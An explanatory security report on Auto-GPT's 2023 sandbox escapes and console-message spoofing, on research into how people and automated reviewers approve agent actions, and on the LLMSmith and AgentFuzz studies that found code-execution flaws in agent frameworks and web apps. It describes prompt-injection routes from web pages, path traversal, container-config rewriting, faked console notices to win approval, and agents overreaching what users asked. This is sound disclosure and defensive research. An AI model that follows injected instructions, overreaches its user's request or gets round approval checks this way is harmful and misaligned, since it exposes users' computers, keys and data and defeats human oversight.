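The first escape, CVE-2023-37273, affected some users of the Docker version. Auto-GPT's developers recommended starting the container with a file that lists the host folders to share with it and the privileges to grant it, so whoever controls that file decides how strong the sandbox is.

The start-up file in Auto-GPT's official documentation shared three folders with the container, for the agent's workspace, stored data and logs, and the container could not reach the file itself. But the project's code repository contained a different start-up file with the same name. According to the project's GitHub advisory, this one shared the whole project folder, including the start-up file, without write protection.

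Malicious code inside the container could therefore rewrite the file that set the container's own limits. Docker reads this file only when it starts a container, so the altered settings would take effect at the next launch and give the attacker control of the host.

An attacker didn't have to wait long for that launch. After changing the file, Positive Security's test code shut Auto-GPT down so that the user would start it again. Few users would have found a shutdown suspicious. One user, commenting on the announcement of version 0.4.3, wrote that the program had been "plagued by crashes".

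The flaw affected people who copied the repository and started the container from its main folder, in any version before 0.4.3. Positive Security noted that this was not the official procedure but thought some users, especially developers, probably followed it. It was an easy mistake to make. Documentation from later that summer explained on a single page how to copy the repository and how to start Auto-GPT with Docker. A reader who followed both sets of instructions in order would have used the repository's start-up file. After the words "If you dare", the page also offered a manual way to start the container that shared the entire current folder.

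The developers fixed the flaw by giving the container read-only access to its start-up file and Docker build file. This blocked the route that Positive Security had reported. Users who couldn't update could make the same change by adding two lines to the start-up file. The rest of the project folder remained shared and writable.

After reading the advisory, a user later questioned this in a GitHub issue and suggested sharing only the folders Auto-GPT needed to save to, such as those for data and logs, and reorganising the program if it saved things elsewhere. This would have followed the principle of least privilege, and the official start-up file already worked that way. The developers' repair was quicker and probably disrupted fewer people's work, but it depended on the developers having identified every file in the folder that mattered to the host.

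Developers still commonly share a project folder with an agent's sandbox. According to University of Cambridge guidance on Docker's newer sandboxes for agents, the agent sees only the current project's working folder by default, but the sandbox does not replace a review of the agent's changes. The Auto-GPT flaw shows why that review matters, because a file changed inside a sandbox can do damage later, when something outside the sandbox uses it.

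### A file name that Auto-GPT did not check

The host version had a sounder design, but it lost this advantage on 19 June, when the developers released a new command for running Python. The command introduced the second escape, CVE-2023-37274.

Proposing the command on 5 June in *Add command for directly executing python code*, erik-megarad (2023) explained that Auto-GPT constantly tried to run Python and usually needed three steps to do it. It first tried to run a file that probably did not exist, then wrote the file, then ran it. Each step cost money because it required another reply from the model. The new command saved and ran the program in one step, which erik-megarad expected to make most tasks more than 200% more efficient.

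The model supplied both the program and a name for the file. Auto-GPT saved the file on the host, outside any sandbox, before passing it to the clean container. According to the project's GitHub advisory, Auto-GPT did not check the name first. A file name can include a path to another folder, so an attacker could use the name to overwrite Python files outside the workspace. This kind of flaw is called path traversal.

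The files within reach included Auto-GPT's own code. This attack, too, took effect only after a restart, because a running Python program has already loaded its main code and does not reload it when the file changes. The next launch would run the attacker's version of Auto-GPT with the user's full permissions. The clean container would not help, because it held only the Python code that the model wrote, and the attacker's code was now part of Auto-GPT.

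Positive Security found that Auto-GPT's older commands for writing files could reach only the workspace by default. The new command did not apply this protection to the file name it received.

The change went through a review. Its author wrote a test, tried the command by hand and opened a discussion on Discord, the chat service that the project used. An automated check reported that the project's tests covered about 85% of the new lines, but this only meant that the tests ran those lines, and a test with an ordinary file name would have passed despite the flaw. On 9 June, just after another developer had merged the command into the main code, the reviewer Pwuts asked why it used a "basename" rather than a "filename". The question was apparently about wording, but it concerned the value that caused the flaw. Programmers normally use "basename" for a file name without any folders in it, and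 the code did not enforce that.

Only people who ran Auto-GPT 0.4.1 or 0.4.2 directly on the host were exposed. For those who could not update, the advisory recommended running it in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) or another environment where damaged files would not matter.

The developers first repaired the command itself. In version 0.4.5, released on 17 July, they moved the checks on file paths into shared code that wraps the commands, according to Auto-GPT's *Releases*. The second escape arose because someone had left out the check, so this was a more lasting improvement. Developers no longer had to write the check from scratch for each new command.

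### From report to public record

Positive Security's timeline, the release dates in Auto-GPT's *Tags* and the CVE records show how the disclosure went, almost day by day.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 June | Positive Security begins testing Auto-GPT |
| 9 June | The developers merge the new Python command |
| 14 June | Positive Security reports the code execution, the first escape and a way to manipulate console messages, using a contact form and the founder's email address; the Auto-GPT team confirms receipt |
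| 19 June | The developers release versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2, which introduce the second escape |
| 20 June | Positive Security reports the second escape by email; the project opens a security channel on Discord, where the researchers also report a bypass of the denylist for shell commands |
| 21 June | The developers merge a fix for the second escape |
| 26 June | They merge a fix for the first escape |
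| 27 June | They merge a fix for the console messages |
| 28 June | They release version 0.4.3 with all three fixes |
| 29 June | Positive Security publishes its findings; GitHub reserves the CVE numbers |
| 10 July | The project publishes its advisories |
| 13 July | The CVE records appear |

Auto-GPT's maintainers closed both escapes in a release two weeks after the first report, which was quick for any software project and especially for one less than three months old. The fix for the second escape took one day. LangChain, by comparison, took about three months to release a fix after NVIDIA reported its SQL flaw. Positive Security waited for Auto-GPT's release before publishing, as coordinated disclosure requires.

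The project was poorly prepared to receive a security report. The researchers had to use a general contact form and write to the founder, and it took six days to set up a channel where they could discuss the flaws with the maintainers. All the fixes followed within a week. The channel may have helped, but the maintainers had also just finished a release and may have had more time.

The developers merged the new command five days before they received a report that malicious web pages could make Auto-GPT run code, so it would be unfair to blame them for adding the flaw after a warning. But they released the command five days after the report, and it would have been reasonable to take another look first, since the command's only purpose was to run code. The project was moving very fast, with 13 numbered versions between 12 April and 28 June. In the notes for version 0.4.1, the developers advertised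 the change as "More reliable Python code execution".

A few people did much of the repair work. According to the release lists, erik-megarad, who wrote the vulnerable command, also fixed the first escape. Wladastic, whom the project had thanked for testing the previous release, fixed the second. The account lukas-eu contributed a fix for the console messages. Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-25876* (2023), an entry in a vulnerability database, credits the same account with finding the first escape, so one of the people who found the flaws apparently helped fix them.

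### What users learned, and when

The project told users very little about any of this. Auto-GPT's notes for version 0.4.3 called it a "maintenance release" and highlighted better summaries, more precise cost estimates and a prompt for a missing OpenAI key. The fixes for the escapes were further down in a long list of changes. The title of one, "Fix up Python execution commands", did not indicate a security problem. The other mentioned that the start-up file could no longer be written, but only a reader who already knew why that was dangerous would have seen its significance.

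Positive Security published a detailed account of the attacks, with working demonstration code, the day after the fix. Maintainers sometimes keep a security fix quiet so that users can update before attackers learn of the flaw, but that can't have achieved much here. The project issued no advisory telling users to update until 11 days after the account appeared, and the CVE records that some automated scanners rely on followed three days later.

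Auto-GPT first mentioned security in a release announcement on 11 July, for version 0.4.4. After describing improvements to Azure support and plugins, the announcement said only that the release "plugs security".

The records are mostly reliable, but some details are inconsistent. GCVE lists every version before 0.4.3 as vulnerable to the second escape, although the command first appeared in 0.4.1, according to its description. Positive Security's post lists versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 in its summary but starts the range at 0.4.0 in its overview. These errors do little harm, because a scanner would have warned some users of older versions about a flaw they didn't have, and they needed to update anyway because of the first escape. MITRE's record for LangChain's math chain probably had the opposite error, which is more serious.

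GitHub rated the second escape slightly less severe than the first, mainly because it considered the attack more difficult. The original record gives the second escape a score of 7.6, while the copy in the US National Vulnerability Database shows 7.5 for the same inputs. The database's own analysts scored it 7.8. They assumed that the attack required no action from the user, although it needed a restart, and that the damage stayed within the vulnerable component, which is odd for a sandbox escape.

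In October 2024, the US agency CISA added its assessments of both escapes to their CVE Program records. It rated the technical impact of each as total and the attack as impossible to automate, and it listed no exploitation. The lack of listed exploitation is somewhat reassuring, but most of the likely victims were individuals experimenting on their own computers. If a computer behaved strangely after a session with Auto-GPT, its owner might never have suspected a web page or reported the problem to a government agency.

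### What version 0.4.3 could not fix

Positive Security's overview lists five problems. Version 0.4.3 fixed three of them: the two escapes and the console messages, each of which has a CVE number. The overview lists the other two as affecting "All versions". One was the bypass of the denylist for shell commands, a feature that was off by default. The other was the attack that made the rest possible, in which text on a web page led the model to run code.

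The researchers saw no reliable way to prevent that attack, because language models don't cleanly separate data from instructions. They considered a design by the programmer Simon Willison that keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do, but concluded that it would not work for Auto-GPT. Auto-GPT's core idea was to let the result of each command influence the next, and it could not do research without this.

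The fixes were still worth having. Before them, a malicious page could take control of the user's whole computer, but afterwards its code was confined to the container unless someone found another way out. In the Docker version, the code could still take the OpenAI key and anything the user had put in the workspace. To keep it from running at all, the user still had to read each proposed command and refuse the wrong one.

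## Auto-GPT: approval prompts and faked console messages

Auto-GPT asked its user for that decision before every command. According to its early instructions, the user could approve the command, approve a chosen number of commands in advance, give the model feedback or quit. Positive Security explained that the developers designed the interface around this prompt because the agent could easily go off track. They seem to have had a confused agent in mind rather than a hostile web page. Most people would notice an agent researching the wrong headphones, but to spot malicious code they would have to read a Python program and work out what it will do.

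### Approving one command, several or all of them

Advance approval was riskier than it looked, because Auto-GPT had not yet generated most of the commands it covered. A user who read a sensible proposal and approved the next five commands had seen at most one of them.

Positive Security used advance approval in its demonstration. The researchers played a naive user who trusted Auto-GPT to keep to the three-step plan it had outlined at the start. Auto-GPT departed from the plan, and the researchers advised users to avoid advance approval. Auto-GPT also tended to search the web whenever it ran into an error, so choosing a task that needed no internet access was not a reliable precaution.

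Continuous mode removed the approval prompts. The developers marked it with a skull and a warning sign, and cautioned that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this warning from an early README that still described the program as one that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". AutoGPT's command-line documentation has kept the warning and also describes a setting that limits the number of continuous steps. This limit helps prevent large bills, but an attacker may need only a step or two.

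The disclaimer in Auto-GPT's README made users accept the risk of data loss and system failure. It held them "solely responsible" for anything they did based on the program's output and required them to make sure that the agent's actions were legal. Users also agreed to cover the developers' losses and legal fees if their use of the program led to a claim. Free software normally comes without a warranty, but this indemnity went further than most open-source licences.

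This made some sense, because only the user was present when the agent acted. But neither the disclaimer nor the warning about continuous mode mentioned that the agent might be following instructions from a stranger's web page, so users took responsibility for a judgement without being told what they most needed to look for.

### Control codes in the console

The approval prompt could protect users only if they could trust the console messages around it. CVE-2023-37275, which Positive Security reported in June 2023 along with the first sandbox escape, let attackers fake those messages.

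Auto-GPT ran in a terminal, a text window that treats certain sequences of characters, called control codes, as instructions, such as to change the text's colour. The program used colours to mark different types of system messages. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-37275* (2023), these included messages that users needed to review and control the agent's commands. Auto-GPT printed the model's "thoughts" in the same window, and before version 0.4.3 it did not remove control codes from them. If a malicious web page got the model to repeat such codes, the terminal would execute them, and the attacker's text could look like a notice from Auto-GPT itself.

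In the worst case, a false notice could have told the user to approve a series of upcoming commands. Positive Security's researchers only managed to turn the text of the model's plan green. Their attempts at more extensive control failed because it was hard to make the model include an exact string in its thoughts. The advisory's description of misleading messages is a reasonable inference from the flaw, but nobody had demonstrated a convincing fake message.

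GitHub gave the flaw a CVSS score of 3.1, which counts as low. That score is for an attack that is difficult, requires some action by the user, and does minor damage to the system's integrity and none to its confidentiality or availability. Two weeks after publication, the US National Vulnerability Database added a score of 4.3 (OpenCVE, 2023). Changing only the difficulty from hard to easy gives exactly 4.3, so the analysts probably disagreed about that. GitHub's rating fits the evidence better, since the people who discovered the flaw could not exploit it fully.

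Both scores would understate the danger of a fake console message that fooled a user, because they cover only the message itself. The serious harm would come from the command the user then approved.

The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.4.3. OSV gives the affected range as everything before 0.4.3, but its list of affected versions ends at 0.4.1 and omits 0.4.2. The fix was possible because control codes have a known form that ordinary software can find and remove, but no comparable filter can catch every misleading sentence.

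### A plan that did not bind the agent

Users also judged commands by the plan that the model printed with them, and a plan could mislead them even without control codes. The software displayed the plan but carried out only the command. A plan that was accurate when the model wrote it could be out of date once the model read another web page.

Positive Security listed both the faked messages and the mismatch between Auto-GPT's stated plans and its actions as ways for an attacker to get a user's approval. Only the faked messages received a CVE number, because the mismatch resulted from a design in which each result could change the next step.

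Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, took account of a similar problem when it developed an automated reviewer to replace most approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. In tests, the reviewer did worse when it also received those explanations and the results of earlier commands. Auto-GPT, by contrast, showed its users the agent's explanation with every command.

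### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve most of them too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

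Whether people refuse dangerous requests matters more. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

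Anthropic published these results to justify making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they would not lose their own files if they made a mistake, and people may be more careful on their own computers. This could explain a low refusal rate, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate fell so sharply as testers saw more prompts.

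*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. This is worrying because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

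Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A warning like the one in Auto-GPT's README is therefore unlikely to make users review actions more closely, though the correlation doesn't show that knowing about the risks makes people careless.

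Frequent prompts also drive people to turn the prompts off. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that approving requests defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, much like Auto-GPT's continuous mode. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox, a rule that looks narrow but permits almost anything.

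*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of lost or damaged files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without approval prompts.

Some users who approve fewer actions by hand still supervise their agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it is much less useful against malicious code, which may finish running before anyone reacts.

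### Why people stop reading warnings

Habituation is psychologists' term for a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. People form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. When a similar warning appears, they unconsciously match it to that model and pay less attention to the new warning. This happens even to people who take security seriously.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), used brain scans and eye tracking to study how people tune out warnings over a working week. Participants' attention to warnings declined over the five days and recovered only partly between days. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and became much less likely to heed warnings about the apps' permissions. Warnings that changed in appearance lost considerably less of their effect.

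People also pay less attention to messages they see often. In one earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues review, showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. Auto-GPT offered the same choices before every command, whether the command read a file or ran a program. Over a long session, users would have learned to expect another harmless request.

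These studies concern brief warnings about websites and apps, but an agent's request usually takes more effort to understand. The decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests that people also become habituated to agents' requests, although fatigue or boredom could also explain it.

### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't show what makes it harmful. In 31 of the file-damage reports, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, the user might see a request to run a script with an ordinary name, but not the script's contents.

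*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that are hard to judge on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to put the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

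The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
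| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but it roughly doubled the time per decision. Arranging the facts may have helped too, but the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Participants faced far more unsafe requests than a normal user would and had only 12 to judge, so they had little time to grow tired. Even so, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best prompt.

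People can also check carefully and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's results, but their checks often could not have revealed the hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the defect as on tasks where people tended to find it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reading a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. Auto-GPT's users also had a long record to read, since every round added more thoughts and another command to the screen.

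### Keeping approval for consequential actions

The evidence counts against asking for approval before every command, but it doesn't show that approval is useless. Attention partly recovers after a break, and people check requests more carefully when they can see that they matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may often have rejected plans because they disliked the approach, not because the plans were dangerous, but they were evidently reading them.

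Automated reviewers also make mistakes, which is another reason to keep a person involved. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of the overreaching actions in a small set of 52 real cases. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead the Codex reviewer into approving commands. Both companies say their reviewers do not guarantee safety, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

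Letting users decide which actions need a prompt has not worked well so far. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked less overreach than people who were asked about every action, by about 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Seeing fewer prompts did not make them more careful, and they approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

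OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that everyday low-risk actions should run freely inside a restricted environment, or sandbox, while riskier ones should stop for review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and asked the user about the remaining three. A user is much more likely to read three requests than 720, but never sees a dangerous action that the reviewer wrongly approves.

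*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Auto-GPT's developers could not have just required approval only for its most dangerous command, because the agent constantly tried to run Python. They would have needed a sandbox strong enough to make most of those programs harmless. In the set-ups affected by the two escapes, the user's answer at the prompt was the only protection left.

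## A systematic scan of eleven frameworks and 51 apps

The researchers who found the flaws in LangChain and Auto-GPT mostly examined one project at a time. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), a team based mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, looked for the same kind of mistake across many projects. For *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, they built LLMSmith, a tool that searches for ways an outsider could get a framework to run code. They used it on 11 frameworks, including LangChain and Auto-GPT, and then tried to attack 51 public web apps.

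The first version of Liu and colleagues' study, posted in September 2023, reported 13 flaws in six frameworks. *LLM4Shell* (Liu and Li, 2024), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, reported 15 flaws in eight frameworks. The final version of the study, from October 2024, reported 20 flaws in 11 frameworks.

### Following function calls backwards

App developers directly call a framework's public functions, which call other functions inside the framework, and those call others in turn. This call chain sometimes ends in one of the few Python functions that execute code. If the public function that starts the chain accepts a question from a user, that user may be able to influence the code that gets executed.

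LLMSmith uses static analysis, which examines a program's source code without running it. It first searches the framework's files for dangerous functions that execute code, such as exec. In the files where it finds one, it identifies the functions that call it, then traces back through their callers until it reaches a public function or runs out of callers.

One of the call chains in LangChain starts with a public function for spreadsheet files. The function creates an agent that answers questions about tables of data, and the agent uses a tool that passes Python code to exec. A developer who added a question box for spreadsheets to a website could therefore have let strangers run Python on the server without calling exec directly.

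Some of these connections are hard to see because a Python program can call a function without naming it directly. Liu and colleagues wrote rules that handled six of the eight such calls they encountered. Working backwards also saved a lot of time. PyCG, an existing tool for mapping function calls, ran for more than 24 hours on LangChain and LlamaIndex without producing a result. LLMSmith scanned all 11 frameworks in under a minute and found 51 call chains, compared with PyCG's 13.

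LLMSmith gains this speed by not tracking data through the program, so it can't tell whether a user's words would reach the function that executes code. The researchers had to check that by hand. They ran code of their choice through 44 of the 51 chains. The other seven, or 13.7%, were false positives. LLMSmith had pieced together only about one of those seven incorrectly. The rest were real chains, but either the user could not control what reached the final function or the framework had some protection in place, as Auto-GPT did.

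### Twenty flaws in ten frameworks

The 44 usable chains amounted to 20 flaws. Nineteen let an attacker execute code, and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the flaws, and the work led to 13 CVE numbers, six of them with a severity score of 9.8. The team received $1,350 in bug bounties.

The scan found no flaws in Auto-GPT, so all 20 were in the other ten frameworks. Three of the LangChain flaws share one CVE number, and the two in a small project called pandas-llm share another, so counting flaws with the same number as one would give 17. Someone else had already discovered the flaw in LangChain's load_prompt function, and the 13 CVE numbers evidently don't include it.

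| Framework | GitHub stars | Call chains | Flaws | Protection against harmful code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT | 159,000 | 2 | 0 | A separate container for each run |
| LangChain | 81,800 | 15 | 5 | None |
| MetaGPT | 38,600 | 4 | 2 | None |
| LlamaIndex | 30,500 | 3 | 2 | None at first, then an inadequate fix |
| Langflow | 14,800 | 11 | 2 | Limits on when code could run, which attackers could bypass |
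| PandasAI | 10,100 | 5 | 3 | A home-made sandbox, which attackers could bypass |
| vanna | 6,200 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Griptape | 1,400 | 3 | 1 | None |
| langroid | 1,400 | 2 | 1 | None |
| Lagent | 742 | 3 | 1 | None |
| pandas-llm | 18 | 2 | 2 | A sandbox that did not work as intended |

LangChain was the easiest to attack. Its PALChain module and its agents for data tables ran whatever code the model wrote, and a plain request could exploit them. In most of the other frameworks, the researchers first had to get the model to ignore its instructions or safety training.

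This resistance was largely accidental. PandasAI, for example, which answers questions about tables of data, places each question in a long template with a description of the data and an instruction to write Python code. The developers wrote the template to get better answers, but it also made the model less likely to follow a short malicious request. Liu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text drew the model's attention away from the request, which is plausible. Whatever the reason, the effect disappeared once they reworded their requests.

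PandasAI's developers wrote their own sandbox, which restricted the keywords and functions that the model's code could use, so an attacker had to get past both the model and the sandbox. The researchers found two flaws that let them get past both and run code, and a third that let them read and write files, which the sandbox permitted. The sandbox had the same problem as PALChain's denylist.

LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to documents and databases, shows how hard such flaws are to repair. Its component for querying tables ran model-written code without checking it, and the flaw was still unfixed when Liu and colleagues posted the first version of their paper. LlamaIndex later released a fix, but the researchers bypassed it in version 0.10.25. They list no CVE number for this bypass, so security scanners could easily miss it.

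The researchers added MetaGPT, vanna, Griptape, Lagent and langroid after the first version of their study. All five frameworks ran model-written code without checking it. MetaGPT, in which several agents work together on a project, had two such flaws, one of which received a CVE number only in 2024. LangChain's math chain had been a public example of this mistake since early 2023, but other developers evidently hadn't learned from it.

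### The case for containers

The researchers found a flaw in every framework where LLMSmith found a route to code execution, except Auto-GPT. They scanned Auto-GPT 0.4.7, which already contained the fixes for both sandbox escapes and still ran model-written Python in a separate container.

The researchers were nevertheless unenthusiastic about containers. In their talk, Liu and Li dismissed Docker as too time-consuming and called home-made sandboxes and prompt filters inadequate. The final paper says that Auto-GPT's approach loses a lot of efficiency, and cites the start-up-file flaw as evidence that it was not foolproof. But that flaw affected the Docker version of Auto-GPT, which did not run generated code in a separate container.

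The scan's results support using containers more strongly than the researchers do. Starting a container takes time, but Auto-GPT already had to wait for the model before every step, so its users would probably have accepted a further delay. The delay would be a bigger problem for a website that answers thousands of short questions. The paper's recommendations include isolating the code, for example by limiting what its process can do or by using a cloud service to run it on another machine.

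One framework is not much evidence. LLMSmith also looked only for a few functions that execute code, so the clean result doesn't rule out other security problems in Auto-GPT.

### Choosing and testing the apps

A vulnerable function in a framework can do harm only once someone builds an app with it. Liu and colleagues searched GitHub and found 453 projects that used at least one of six vulnerable functions from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI. Developers often link to a working copy of their app from its GitHub page. LLMSmith collected 2,398 web addresses from these pages and filtered them to 157, of which 65 led to apps. The researchers then dropped apps that did not work, required an invitation or did not contain a vulnerable function.

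To find apps without public source code, the researchers drew up search terms such as "data analysis" and "csv" from the descriptions of the GitHub projects and entered them in two online directories of AI apps. They also looked on social networks. This produced 136 apps, but the researchers excluded many for charging for use, requiring a complicated registration or failing to load. They found the source code of eight apps and counted these with the first group. The final set had 24 apps with known source code and 27 without.

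LLMSmith tested the apps in stages through their websites, as an ordinary visitor would use them. It first sent a simple calculation to see whether the app worked. It then checked whether the app actually ran code, because a model can make up a convincing result. One app had returned strange output for a file, and its developer confirmed that it couldn't run code at all. LLMSmith therefore set three problems that models of the time could hardly solve without running a program. Twenty apps passed by answering at least two correctly.

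LLMSmith then tried to run system commands, contact an outside computer and finally gain lasting control of the server. According to the paper's first version, a complete successful attack took 97 seconds on average, most of it spent interacting with the website.

| Result | Source code known (24 apps) | Source code unknown (27 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| App malfunctioned | 7 | 6 |
| App could not run code | 1 | 9 |
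| App restricted what users could ask | 1 | 2 |
| App ran the code in the user's browser | 0 | 2 |
| Attack failed for another or unknown reason | 1 | 5 |
| SQL injection succeeded | 1 | 0 |
| Code execution succeeded | 13 | 3 |
| Code execution led to lasting control | 11 | 3 |
| Lasting control led to full administrator rights | 2 | 2 |

The researchers could exploit 17 of the 51 apps, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection. They gained lasting control of the server in 14 apps and full administrator rights in four. Two of those four were already running with administrator rights, which violates the principle of least privilege. The other two had badly set permissions that let an attacker acquire those rights.

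Seven of the 16 apps that allowed code execution ran LLMSmith's commands immediately. Another seven ran them only after LLMSmith overcame the model's resistance, and the other two only after it got around restrictions on the code.

An attacker who controls the server can also harm the app's other users. Liu and colleagues changed the answers that other users received on their own copy of one app, and made it record the OpenAI keys users entered while it continued to work normally. In another demonstration, the app told users to download a file that supposedly provided an access code but could have contained malware. Someone who took over Auto-GPT got one person's computer, but a web app may have thousands of users who never see the attacker's text and have no approval prompt to refuse.

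### Apps with known and unknown source code

The researchers succeeded against 14 of the 24 apps with known source code (58.3%) but only 3 of the 27 without it (11.1%). They chose the two groups in different ways, which is the main reason the study doesn't support the conclusion that developers can protect an app by keeping its code private.

Most apps in the first group were chosen because their code contained a function that the researchers already knew how to exploit. Apps in the second group were chosen only because they had similar descriptions. The researchers could not check whether these apps used a vulnerable framework. Nine of them turned out not to run code at all, which was unrelated to whether their source code was private.

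Leaving out the apps that malfunctioned or could not run code makes the comparison somewhat fairer. Among the rest, the researchers succeeded against 14 of 16 apps with known source code (88%) and 3 of 12 without (25%). The gap is still large, but some of those 12 apps may not have used a vulnerable function.

Access to the code also helped the researchers, because they could see what an app did with a request and adapt their attack. With a private app, they had to guess from its answers, so private code can slow down an attacker. But the attacks on five of the private apps failed for reasons such as usage limits or causes that the researchers could not identify, and an attacker with more time might have succeeded. The researchers gained lasting control of all three private apps they broke into, and administrator rights on two of them. A better test would have one team attack a set of apps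 with the source code and another attack the same apps without it.

The overall success rate of one in three has similar limits. It confirms that the attacks work on public apps, but Liu and colleagues deliberately looked for apps that were likely to be vulnerable, and they note that some were only experiments. The share of vulnerable apps among all those built on language models could be much lower, though they say the result confirms the "prevalence" of real-world attacks.

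Two private apps had a convincing defence. They ran the model's code in the user's browser with Pyodide, a version of Python built for browsers. Any malicious code a visitor asks for then runs on the visitor's own computer instead of the server. Few developers used this method, perhaps because Pyodide supports a limited number of Python libraries and can be slow to load at first.

### Slow repairs and unanswered reports

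Liu and colleagues reported all the flaws they found. Developers of eight of the 11 frameworks replied within one or two days. Auto-GPT had no flaw to report, so those eight were probably out of ten contacted. The repairs took much longer than the replies, even though the developers had promised to act promptly.

In the 2023 version of the paper, the researchers thought this was because developers were still concentrating on new features. The final version puts more emphasis on how difficult the flaws are to fix, and PandasAI and LlamaIndex give some support to that explanation. PandasAI's developers attempted a patch within a day, but the 2023 version still concluded that the frameworks as a group lacked effective fixes, and LlamaIndex's later fix failed.

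The app developers were harder to reach. Seven of the reports had received no reply when the paper was finalized. Those who replied took two to three days on average, and some reduced the danger within two hours. The unanswered reports may have concerned abandoned experiments, but an abandoned app can stay online and keep accepting users' files and OpenAI keys.

LangChain, LlamaIndex and Streamlit (a platform on which many of these apps ran) also began to warn developers about functions that execute code. The warnings were useful for people starting a new project but did less for existing apps, whose developers had to notice them and change their code.

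### AgentFuzz and testing by experiment

Later tools were designed to find such flaws with less manual checking. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team led from Fudan University, presented AgentFuzz, which uses fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program many times with varied inputs to see what goes wrong. Ordinary fuzzing tools alter files or strings of characters, but random changes to a sentence rarely produce a request that an agent would act on.

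AgentFuzz first identifies the places in an agent's code where a dangerous operation occurs. Agents' tools usually have descriptive names, and AgentFuzz gives these names to a language model, which writes requests that should get the agent to use the tool that leads to the operation. AgentFuzz then runs the agent, measures how close each request came to the operation and rewrites the most promising ones. It reports a flaw only if a harmless test value reaches the operation.

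The team tested 20 popular open-source agents that offered a web service. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. The flaws had received 23 CVE numbers by publication. AgentFuzz found three flaws in AutoGPT, though LLMSmith had found none in an earlier version. It found nothing new in PandasAI or vanna, where LLMSmith had previously found flaws.

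AgentFuzz needed about 69 hours of computing time for all 20 agents, and the language model cost at most $6.90 per agent. Both attackers and maintainers of small projects could afford that.

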